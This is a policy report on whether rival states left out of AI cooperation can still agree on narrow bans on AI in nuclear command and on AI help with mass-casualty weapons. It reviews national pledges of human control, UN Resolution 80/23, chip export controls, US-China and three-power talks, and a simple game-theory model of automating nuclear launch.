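# Can rival states outside AI cooperation still agree on narrow AI bans for nuclear command and mass-casualty weapons?

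## The question, the weapons and the states left out

International cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) covers shared research, common safety standards and rules on who may buy the specialised chips used to train the largest models. Much of it excludes states that its members regard as adversaries. The question is whether those excluded states can still join a few narrow prohibitions on specific acts, known as red lines. One red line would keep AI out of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Another would bar autonomous systems from attacking the networks that states use to command their nuclear forces. A third would deny AI help to anyone trying to make biological or chemical weapons.

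The question arises because excluding a state from AI cooperation does little to reduce the harm it can do. US export rules cut North Korea off from advanced AI chips, but it still has nuclear weapons. States developed nuclear weapons in the 1940s without modern AI, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme without it too. A group of allies that built the best AI in the world and kept all its secrets could still be killed by a pathogen from an outside state, or by a nuclear strike that state launched on a false alarm.

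For their part, China, Russia and North Korea may well see the state with the better AI as the dangerous adversary. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites work from Tsinghua University suggesting that China and Russia increasingly fear better tracking of their mobile missile launchers, which they must be able to hide to count on striking back.

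### How a nuclear order travels

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects attack, decides on nuclear use and sends or withholds the order. The details are secret and differ between countries, as does the meaning of the term. In China, according to Su and colleagues, it refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while the US definition covers the infrastructure for planning, making decisions and directing forces. But every such system has to warn leaders in time and let them carry out their plans. A simplified version of such a system has six steps.

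| Step | What happens | Where AI could enter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Satellites and radars pick up a possible launch | Software sifts sensor data and flags anything unusual |
| Assess | Officers judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and who sent it | Software merges the sources, estimates the likelihood of attack and summarises intelligence |
| Decide | The leader chooses whether and how to respond | Software proposes or ranks options; at the extreme, it makes the choice |
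| Authorise | The leader issues the order and proves that it is genuine | Software checks the codes; at the extreme, it issues a valid order without a person |
| Transmit | The order travels to silos, submarines and aircraft | Software routes messages around damaged or jammed links |
| Launch | Crews carry out the order | Software updates targets and flight paths; at the extreme, it fires without a crew |

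Discussion of AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has concentrated on strategic warning, targeting and decision support. Decision-support software filters warnings, summarises intelligence or proposes options to the people who decide. AI can be used in all three areas without replacing the leader's choice or order, which is what governments' pledges of human control mostly protect.

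The early steps matter because mistakes start and time runs out there. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, Oko, malfunctioned and reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles, one of which struck an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. That is too little time for a committee to deliberate, so states have a strong incentive to use faster machines. Su and colleagues grant that AI could detect an attack sooner and so give leaders more time, but they also note that there have been very few nuclear crises on which to train such a system.

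States can also use AI to attack nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Cyber operations can target command networks before a launch, and anti-satellite weapons can destroy the satellites that give warning and carry messages. States without nuclear weapons can carry out such attacks too. In 2024 and 2025, Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers with AI-guided drones, though AI guidance does not necessarily mean that the drones chose their own targets. A ban on autonomous attacks against NC3 would therefore have to cover many more states than the nine that have nuclear weapons, including some that see such attacks as legitimate self-defence.

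### In, on and out of the loop

Governments usually describe their promises in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a weapon system finds a target and acts on it. A human is *in* the loop when the system cannot act until a person selects and authorises the action. For example, a drone has a human in the loop if it sends video to its pilot and fires only when the pilot picks a target and approves the shot. The US Department of Defense adopted a similar definition in 2012, which is quoted in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

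A human is *on* the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx gun on many warships works this way in automatic mode. It tracks and shoots at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could approve each burst, and the crew can switch it off.

When humans are *out* of the loop, nobody supervises the engagement. Once launched, Israel's Harpy circles over an area until it senses a hostile radar, then dives on it. Using such a weapon against an early-warning radar would be the kind of attack on nuclear command networks that a red line would forbid.

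The distinction matters when someone has to write a ban. A system might begin a retaliatory launch on warning of attack unless an officer cancels it within two minutes. That system has a human on the loop, so a government running it could claim, without quite lying, that it maintained "human control". Su and colleagues found that states have no shared definition of that phrase, and that each may take it to mean a human in the loop, a human on the loop or something else. According to the Arms Control Association, nuclear-armed states had not agreed on any definitions or limits for AI tools in nuclear operations as of July 2026.

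### What existing law already forbids

The term "mass-casualty weapons" covers nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Four instruments govern most of these weapons, but all four predate modern AI and none mentions it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the "P5": China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone. The other members promise not to acquire them and to accept international inspection of their nuclear material. All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, so four of the nine nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty.

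The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins except for peaceful or protective purposes. It has no inspectorate. Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states belong, including North Korea. Israel, the ninth, never signed it, and Egypt signed but has not ratified it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and obliges members to destroy any they hold. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, a permanent body in The Hague, inspects member states. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

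Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, formally binds every member of the United Nations without requiring their signatures. It requires them to refuse support to non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw such attempts at home and to keep control of the relevant materials. It does not limit states' own arsenals.

China and Russia belong to all three treaties, while Israel, a close American partner, belongs to none. Being outside an AI partnership is therefore only a weak guide to which prohibitions a state has already accepted.

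The red lines also differ in how far existing law covers them. The Biological Weapons Convention covers toxins whatever their origin or method of production and is broad enough to cover a germ that software helped to design, so a member that built such a weapon would already be breaking the treaty. A new red line could add a duty to stop AI systems from helping someone else build one. Nothing in the NPT governs how a nuclear-armed state decides to launch, so negotiators would have to write those rules from scratch.

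### The arrangements that exclude

American export controls are the most forceful form of exclusion. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, as Singh recounts in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. In November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the firm operates. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, restated this requirement in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

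The United States has both loosened and tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips. In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip, with a 25 percent payment going to the US government, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. On 16 November 2026, the Bureau restricted the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will give firms from embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips and lists 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A spokesman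 for China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and said the rule broke understandings between the two governments, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

It is less clear how much the controls exclude in practice. Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing power rented abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. If that is roughly right, the controls have done much more to raise the cost of Chinese AI than to prevent it.

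In September 2024, nearly 100 countries met in Seoul for a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that China attended but did not sign the resulting "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding document with a clause on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The clause therefore did not cover two of the world's three largest nuclear arsenals.

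The remaining exclusions appear only in proposals for future institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would train the most powerful models together. Its likely members include the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and some European states. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would let countries import the best chips only if they met international safety rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that borrow from nuclear history, describes a related plan, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace". Its members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly withhold essential inputs from states that stay out.

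Belfield argues that bringing adversaries into the partnership would carry an unacceptable risk of espionage. He acknowledges that his design would prolong the present situation, in which chip restrictions keep China from competing at the frontier, and he expects adversaries to feel threatened. He therefore proposes separate agreements with them later, in which the partnership would share redacted risk assessments and might even accept inspections, so that rivals could check that it was not hiding a training run. This is verification, the agreed means by which one party checks that another keeps its promise, but it applies to the building of models and would not reveal what software a general consults in an early-warning centre.

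### A club, a treaty, or a ban beside the club

A closed club shares something valuable, such as chips, models or research, only with its members. It can move quickly because its members already trust one another, but it places no obligations on outsiders. Hatz reports the criticism that a club of technologically advanced states would deepen global inequality. Critics have also made this complaint about the nuclear order.

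A universal treaty offers the same text to every state. The Chemical Weapons Convention is close to universal, with the same duties for all members and only a handful of states outside it. This is difficult for AI because a treaty broad enough to cover research, chips and standards would require Washington and Beijing to settle the technology dispute that divides them.

The remaining design keeps the club closed and adds a separate ban that outsiders can join without receiving chips, models or a vote. A similar arrangement already exists for chemical and biological weapons. The Australia Group, an informal club of mostly Western exporters, coordinates controls on sensitive materials and equipment without China or Russia, while both countries belong to the conventions banning these weapons. A separate ban requires little trust because nobody hands over any technology. But an excluded state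 gets only the other side's restraint in return for its own, and it may reasonably ask why it should help make its rivals safer while they try to hold back its industry.

There are three positions on such bans. The first is that they are feasible because enemies share an interest in not dying from each other's mistakes, even if they are in conflict over chips. The second is that they would be empty or exploited, because only honest states would keep a promise that nobody can check. Sceptics of this sort can cite the meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, three days after Washington announced the new chip rule. According to the US Treasury Secretary, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on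 human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. The third position is that the bans are drawn in the wrong place, because hardly any government wants a machine to order a nuclear launch and the danger comes several steps earlier, from the software that filters what a leader sees when the alarm sounds.

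## What nuclear-armed states have promised and refused

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly said that people will stay in control of their nuclear weapons. None of the nine voted in favour when the UN General Assembly voted to demand much the same thing in December 2025. Some of their promises cover more of the steps leading to a launch than others, and these governments have so far refused to let anyone else define or supervise those promises.

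### The pledges, word by word

In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended that leading states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The earliest such pledge in the Arms Control Association's collection came from the United Kingdom, which promised in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. The promise is modest because it requires only that political leaders make the final decision. A prime minister could keep it while software ran most of the warning network.

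Two months later the United States, the United Kingdom and France went further, in a joint paper for that year's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. That covers detecting and assessing an attack, which inform the leader's decision, as well as executing the decision, when officers authenticate the order, send it and carry it out. No nuclear-armed state appears to have made a broader promise since.

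How much the promise covers depends on which actions count as "critical". Suppose a program sorts thousands of radar tracks and shows an officer the ten that look most like missiles. The officer checks those ten and briefs the president. A government could fairly claim that a person was involved in informing the decision, even though nobody saw the tracks the program discarded.

The American wording has changed several times. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 kept the three-power formula but replaced "human control and involvement" with a human "in the loop", and applied it to ending nuclear use as well as starting it. Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in executing the President's nuclear decisions, but did not mention informing those decisions. The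 Trump administration restored that part in the US national report to the 2026 NPT review conference, which promises a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the President's decisions.

The 2026 version adds "in all cases" to the 2022 text and drops "all actions critical to". Read literally, the 2022 text requires a person at every critical step, while one person somewhere in the chain that informs the President might satisfy the 2026 text. The drafters may have intended no change, but a rival's lawyers would notice the difference, and no agreed definition exists to settle the matter.

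In September 2024 the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan endorsed the Seoul summit's "Blueprint for Action", whose nuclear clause repeats the 2022 formula almost word for word. China did not sign it, but on 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This short statement matters because two rivals made it jointly. It is much narrower than the Seoul clause, since it omits "informing" and "executing" and covers only the decision. The omission doesn't show that China objected to those two words. China may have declined to sign the blueprint because of one of its many other clauses, and the negotiators in November may simply have wanted the shortest sentence that both leaders could approve.

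The summit process has since lost support. About 60 governments endorsed the Seoul document. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration. This time the United States, like China, did not sign.

China's other relevant text, a November 2025 white paper on arms control, says that human beings must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. Nuclear missiles are presumably covered, but an early-warning satellite, or the software that interprets its data, is not obviously a weapons system. Preventing unauthorised actions means stopping a weapon from going off without orders, which is a different problem from a leader giving a genuine order based on bad information.

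Russia has mostly preferred to make its own statements. In comments to the United Nations on military AI, it called human control over AI-equipped weapons "an important constraint" and said that the person who decides to use force is responsible for it. But it opposed writing terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. Its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference then stated that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the top military and political leadership. Both quotations come from unofficial machine translations, so the exact wording may not be reliable. Even as translated, "the field of nuclear weapons" could cover everything from satellites to silos or only the president's decision, and a "decisive" role for people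 still allows many other tasks to be automated.

India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". In October the Indian delegate at the UN, Manish Tewari, endorsed the principle that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The February version is broader, since "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include moving them or putting them on alert. It is also firmer, because "will" expresses a commitment rather than a principle. India does not seem to have settled on one wording. It is not opposed to binding rules in principle, since it offered in the October speech to turn its policy of never using nuclear weapons first into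 a multilateral legal arrangement.

Pakistan says it supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" and urges every nuclear-weapon state to endorse the principle. Russia wants to keep the term "meaningful human control" out of treaties. Pakistan's statement covers only decisions, but the Seoul blueprint, which it has endorsed, also covers informing and executing them. Pakistan is apparently the only nuclear-armed state outside NATO to have accepted this wider wording.

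Neither Israel nor North Korea is known to have made a comparable statement. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise who will control them. UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) shows that both countries' delegates spoke at a UN meeting on draft nuclear resolutions on 30 October 2025, but neither mentioned the draft that dealt with AI. North Korea's delegate declared his country's nuclear status irreversible.

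North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un the power to decide on their use, but it also requires an automatic and immediate strike if a hostile attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" may mean only that officers would carry out a preset plan without waiting for a new order. Even then, the law does not guarantee that a person will decide at the time whether to strike.

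| State | What it has said | In what form | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the President's decisions | Joint paper and Nuclear Posture Review (2022); statement with China (2024); Seoul blueprint (2024); act of Congress (fiscal 2025); NPT report (2026) | The decision and the information behind it, except in the statement with China (decision only) and the act of Congress (execution only) |
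| United Kingdom | Human political control at all times; human involvement in all critical actions | Defence AI strategy and joint paper (2022); Seoul blueprint (2024) | The decision and the information behind it |
| France | Human involvement in all critical actions | Joint paper (2022), recalled in NPT report (2026); Seoul blueprint (2024) | The decision and the information behind it |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" | NPT report (2026) | Unclear: no particular step named |
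| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons; relevant weapons systems under human control | Statement with the United States (2024); white paper (2025) | The decision and the weapons, not the information |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons will stay under human control | Speeches at the Conference on Disarmament and the UN (2026) | The decision only |
| Pakistan | Meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | Submission to the UN; Seoul blueprint (2024) | The decision only in its own words; the information too through Seoul |
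| Israel | No statement found | None | Nothing |
| North Korea | No statement found | None | Nothing |

Apart from the American statute, which is a domestic statement of policy, these are all political pledges with no legal force and no agreed means of verification. They all concern a state's own weapons, and none commits a state to keeping autonomous systems from attacking another state's nuclear command network.

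### Resolution 80/23

In July 2025, Mexico began consulting other governments about a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls it the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in NC3. Mexico's delegate assured the First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the resolution would create no new body or process and cost nothing.

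The adopted version is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), better known as Resolution 80/23. It has four operative paragraphs, in which the Assembly:

- demands that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons;
- urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell relevant forums voluntarily how they put this into practice, without prejudice to their national security;
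- stresses the need for common understandings and for confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps by which states reduce the risk of misreading one another;
- puts the subject on its agenda for the next session, in autumn 2026.

General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, so the word "demands" has no legal force. The preamble describes the danger more specifically than any of the national pledges, listing distorted decision-making, less time to respond, intrusion by outsiders and hallucinations (false outputs that an AI system presents as fact). It also takes note of the Biden-Xi affirmation and of French and British policy, and urges other states to make similar declarations.

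The First Committee approved the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The remaining nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

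These votes divided AI partners and put some adversaries on the same side. The United States, Britain and France voted with Russia and North Korea. Iran voted in favour, and its delegate said states must never hand nuclear decisions to autonomous systems. Australia and Japan are both US allies that rely on American nuclear protection, but Australia voted for the resolution and Japan abstained.

### Why states that affirm human control voted no

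Russia gave its reasons at length. Its delegate thought it counterproductive to separate nuclear uses of AI from the wider question of strategic stability, the balance in which no nuclear power gains by striking first. He wanted nuclear-armed states to be the main participants in any discussion. He also called the resolution premature because governments had no shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", and said that without one, declarations would be open to any interpretation. This last objection is partly fair, as Russia's own loosely worded pledge shows, but the resolution's third paragraph calls for states to develop the common understandings that Russia said were missing.

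France delivered a joint statement explaining its position and that of the United States and the United Kingdom. According to RSIS, the three states objected that the text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3. The objection has some merit, because the preamble mentions that AI could help to verify disarmament but not that it might make early warning more reliable.

The complaint about balance cannot by itself explain the three votes against, because other governments made the same complaint and either voted yes or abstained. Australia wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities but voted yes. Switzerland also voted yes, although its delegate thought the text should have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Japan cited the need for balance and abstained. India also abstained, arguing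 that AI might improve NC3 and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology.

The scope of the Assembly's request explains some of the resistance. It asked for human control and oversight of entire systems, including radars, data links and planning software, while China and India had made pledges only about decisions or weapons. This difference is a weaker excuse for the United States, Britain and France, whose 2022 commitment also covered informing decisions. But that commitment applied to "all actions critical to" a decision, which is still narrower than every system involved in it.

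The request to publish policies is probably a larger obstacle. Nuclear-armed states keep their command arrangements secret, partly so that enemies cannot work out how to disable them. Mexico made the reporting voluntary and subject to national security, but RSIS suggests that opponents were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. Pakistan abstained, complaining that the resolution ignored how differently nuclear-armed states run their command systems and disclose information about them. It also thought the text was too narrow because AI creates nuclear risks outside NC3.

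A companion resolution on military AI in general, which the Assembly adopted the same day by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions, helps to separate these motives. France, the United Kingdom, China, India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained, so they seem to have objected specifically to the nuclear text. The United States voted against it, though it had voted for a similar resolution in 2024. Klare quotes the American delegation's warning against "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". An administration with that view would probably have voted against almost any text Mexico could have written.

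The votes are better evidence that nuclear-armed states reject outside supervision than that they reject human control. The United States repeated its own pledge five months later. But a government that intended to automate part of its warning and command system would have voted the same way and could have given the same reasons.

Mexico's concessions won over none of the nine nuclear-armed states. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had given up much of its ambition in the search for agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had withheld their support anyway. Switzerland's delegate worried instead that the draft was too vague, because it did not address what is special about human control in the nuclear field and gave little idea of how follow-up work should proceed. A binding ban would have the same weakness if it required "human control" without specifying who must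 do what, and at which step. States could easily accept such a ban because almost nothing they did would violate it.

### The same issue at the UN in 2026

The next opportunity was the NPT review conference, for which the United States, Russia and France submitted the reports described above. It ended in May 2026 without consensus on a final document. It is unclear whether the failed draft mentioned AI.

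The First Committee met again in the autumn, with AI in nuclear command on the agenda as Resolution 80/23 required. It is unclear whether the committee voted on a successor text. The wider mood on disarmament was poor. Jiji Press (2026) reports that the committee adopted Japan's annual resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7, with China, Russia and North Korea voting against and the United States and France abstaining.

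Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, held their first review conference at the end of 2026. There, 75 member states called on nuclear-armed governments to keep their weapons entirely under human control and warned of the risks of building AI into nuclear command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026). The states most willing to adopt such a rule therefore have no nuclear weapons for it to constrain.

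### Washington and Beijing talk again

Meanwhile the United States and China had reopened the subject between themselves. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Days later, the South China Morning Post reports, China and Russia issued a joint statement warning that Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defence system, would have "serious negative consequences for international security". China and Russia also agreed to keep in contact on nuclear arms control.

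Beijing and Moscow fear that AI will expose their mobile launchers, and missile defence adds to that fear. If American interceptors could also stop the missiles that survived a first strike, China and Russia would be even less able to retaliate. Russia insists on discussing AI in this wider context, which extends the discussion far beyond who gives the launch order.

The two governments made more concrete commitments in September, when Xi visited the United States. According to a White House fact sheet, they agreed to hold a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some have compared the channel to the Cold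 War "red telephone", but that it was not clear what kind of incident would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other.

The channel would be a confidence-building measure. For example, if one side's software went out of control in the other's networks, officials could use the channel to explain quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. The channel would not limit what either side connects to its nuclear forces.

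The fact sheet included a promise that the dialogue would meet by November, but it is unclear whether it did. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, but a conversation between leaders can't replace a working meeting of officials who know how the systems operate.

### What the leaders signed in Shenzhen, and what Bessent reported

On 19 November 2026 Trump held separate talks with Xi and with President Putin in Shenzhen, and the three then met together. All three powers issued a written declaration. Trump and Xi also reached a separate understanding about military AI, which is known from an American official's spoken account.

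The declaration has no AI clause. The English text in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four numbered points. The first commits the three countries to reforming the United Nations, and the second to increasing supplies of refined petroleum products. In the third, the leaders insist that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction. The fourth reaffirms that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a line that Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed in 1985, and announces a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The Spanish text in Infobae's *El texto completo de la “Declaración sobre la paz* (2026) has the same four points, and Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the declaration omits.

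The promised nuclear dialogue has no date. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it. Trump proposed talks on cutting the three arsenals, Infobae reports, but China has consistently refused three-way reductions, arguing that its own arsenal is much smaller. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi instead asked for open communication channels and mechanisms to prevent and manage crises. If the dialogue begins, rules on behaviour in a crisis look like an easier subject than warhead numbers.

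The United Kingdom and France were left out of the Shenzhen arrangement, although they have promised human involvement at more stages of a nuclear decision than China has. Russia was included, even though the organisers of the Seoul summit on military AI had excluded it from that meeting.

The evidence for the Trump-Xi understanding on AI is weaker. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent giving several versions of it in a CNBC interview on 20 November. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then added in the same sentence that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

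These versions differ in scope. A rule about *any* military decision would cover a drone choosing a truck to hit, while a rule about major operations would cover only something like an invasion, a large missile attack or, presumably, a nuclear strike, though none of the quoted remarks mentions nuclear weapons. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word Biden and Xi used in 2024. An officer who is only on the loop is still involved, and so is one who approves a machine's recommendation in ten seconds because there is no time to question it.

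The Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. Liao agreed with Trump and Xi on this point, but said there was still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Trump gave a vaguer account than Bessent, telling NBC that he and Xi had discussed AI and agreed that guardrails were good.

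Since no written statement from the talks contains the understanding, the 2024 sentence is still the firmest joint statement by Washington and Beijing on AI and nuclear weapons. Bessent's version goes further in some respects, because it also covers conventional operations and comes from an administration that has otherwise opposed international rules on AI. But a Chinese official who wanted to hold Washington to it could cite only a transcript of a television interview, and an American official would have no Chinese text to cite.

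The two sets of talks promised in 2026 also cover separate subjects. The three-power declaration promises talks on nuclear risks but does not mention AI, while the September fact sheet, as Berkowitz reports it, promises US-China talks on AI but does not mention nuclear weapons. Officials could raise AI in nuclear command in either set of talks, but no written commitment by their leaders requires them to.

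## The case that enemies can agree on narrow bans

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents while they were still fighting over chips. The reasoning that best explains such a bargain comes from *Strategy and Arms Control*, which the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin published in 1961, before Washington and Moscow had signed any treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals. The book treats arms control as part of military strategy, though many people then saw it as a step towards disarmament and so as an alternative to strategy. It defines arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive if it happens or cheaper to prepare for. This can include unwritten understandings and cooperation that doesn't reduce the number of weapons.

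The argument begins with the premise that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites Schelling for the idea that war is not a zero-sum game, in which one side wins whatever the other loses. If a faulty sensor started a nuclear war between the United States and China, both would lose. According to an article in War on the Rocks (2026), both governments worry about AI's role in nuclear decisions. China's 2021 position paper on military AI listed strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the risks, and the Chinese account of the September 2026 summit includes the line that AI "must be kept under human control". But a government that has decided to attack does not share the interest in avoiding war, so the argument gives it no reason to hold back.

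Schelling and Halperin also held that some restraints serve both sides' interests without changing the balance of power. A treaty that cuts missile numbers does change it, so the two sides bargain over every missile. A promise that no machine will order a launch doesn't require either side to give up missiles, submarines or chips. But a rule that treats both sides the same on paper can still weaken one more than the other. A state whose leaders could die in the first minutes of a war gives up more by forgoing automatic retaliation than a state with submarines hidden at sea.

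The remaining premise is that rivals can keep such restraints without being friends, because an accident would kill each side's own people too. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019, including through periods of high tension. According to Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), "mutual interest, not mutual trust" has kept them going. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since talking requires much less of a government than giving up a military option does.

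### What automating a launch is worth

Even if every premise holds, a ban is useful only in some circumstances, which the following example illustrates with invented numbers. Two identical states each decide whether to keep people in charge of launching nuclear weapons or to automate the launch. Automating brings a state a benefit, *v*, because an enemy can no longer prevent retaliation by killing its leaders or cutting their communications. It also adds a yearly chance, *q*, of an accidental nuclear war, in which each state would suffer a loss, *L*. If *q* is 1 in 1,000 and *L* is 10,000 units, the expected loss, *qL*, is 10 units a year for each state.

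If neither state automates, both get zero. If only one automates, it gets *v* − *qL*, while its rival gets none of the benefit and is left with −*qL*. If both automate, two systems could fail, so each state gets *v* − 2*qL*.

| Value of automating (*v*) | Neither automates | One automates alone | Both automate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0 each | −4 for that state, −10 for its rival | −14 each |
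| 15 | 0 each | +5 for that state, −10 for its rival | −5 each |
| 25 | 0 each | +15 for that state, −10 for its rival | +5 each |

A state that automates changes its own result by *v* − *qL*, whatever its rival does. When *v* is 6, automating leaves a state worse off by 4, so neither state automates even without an agreement. The same is true whenever *v* is below *qL*, and in these cases a pledge only reassures the two states.

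When *v* is 15, each state gains 5 by automating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore automate and end up at −5, although each would get zero if neither automated. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises whenever *v* lies between *qL* and 2*qL*. A treaty could change what the states do in this case, but each would still gain 5 by cheating, so each would want some way to check on the other.

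When *v* is above 2*qL*, as it is at 25, both states gain by automating and neither wants a ban. Their neighbours might still want one, because a third country would get none of the benefit and could suffer from an accident in either system. This may help to explain why support for Resolution 80/23 came from states without nuclear weapons.

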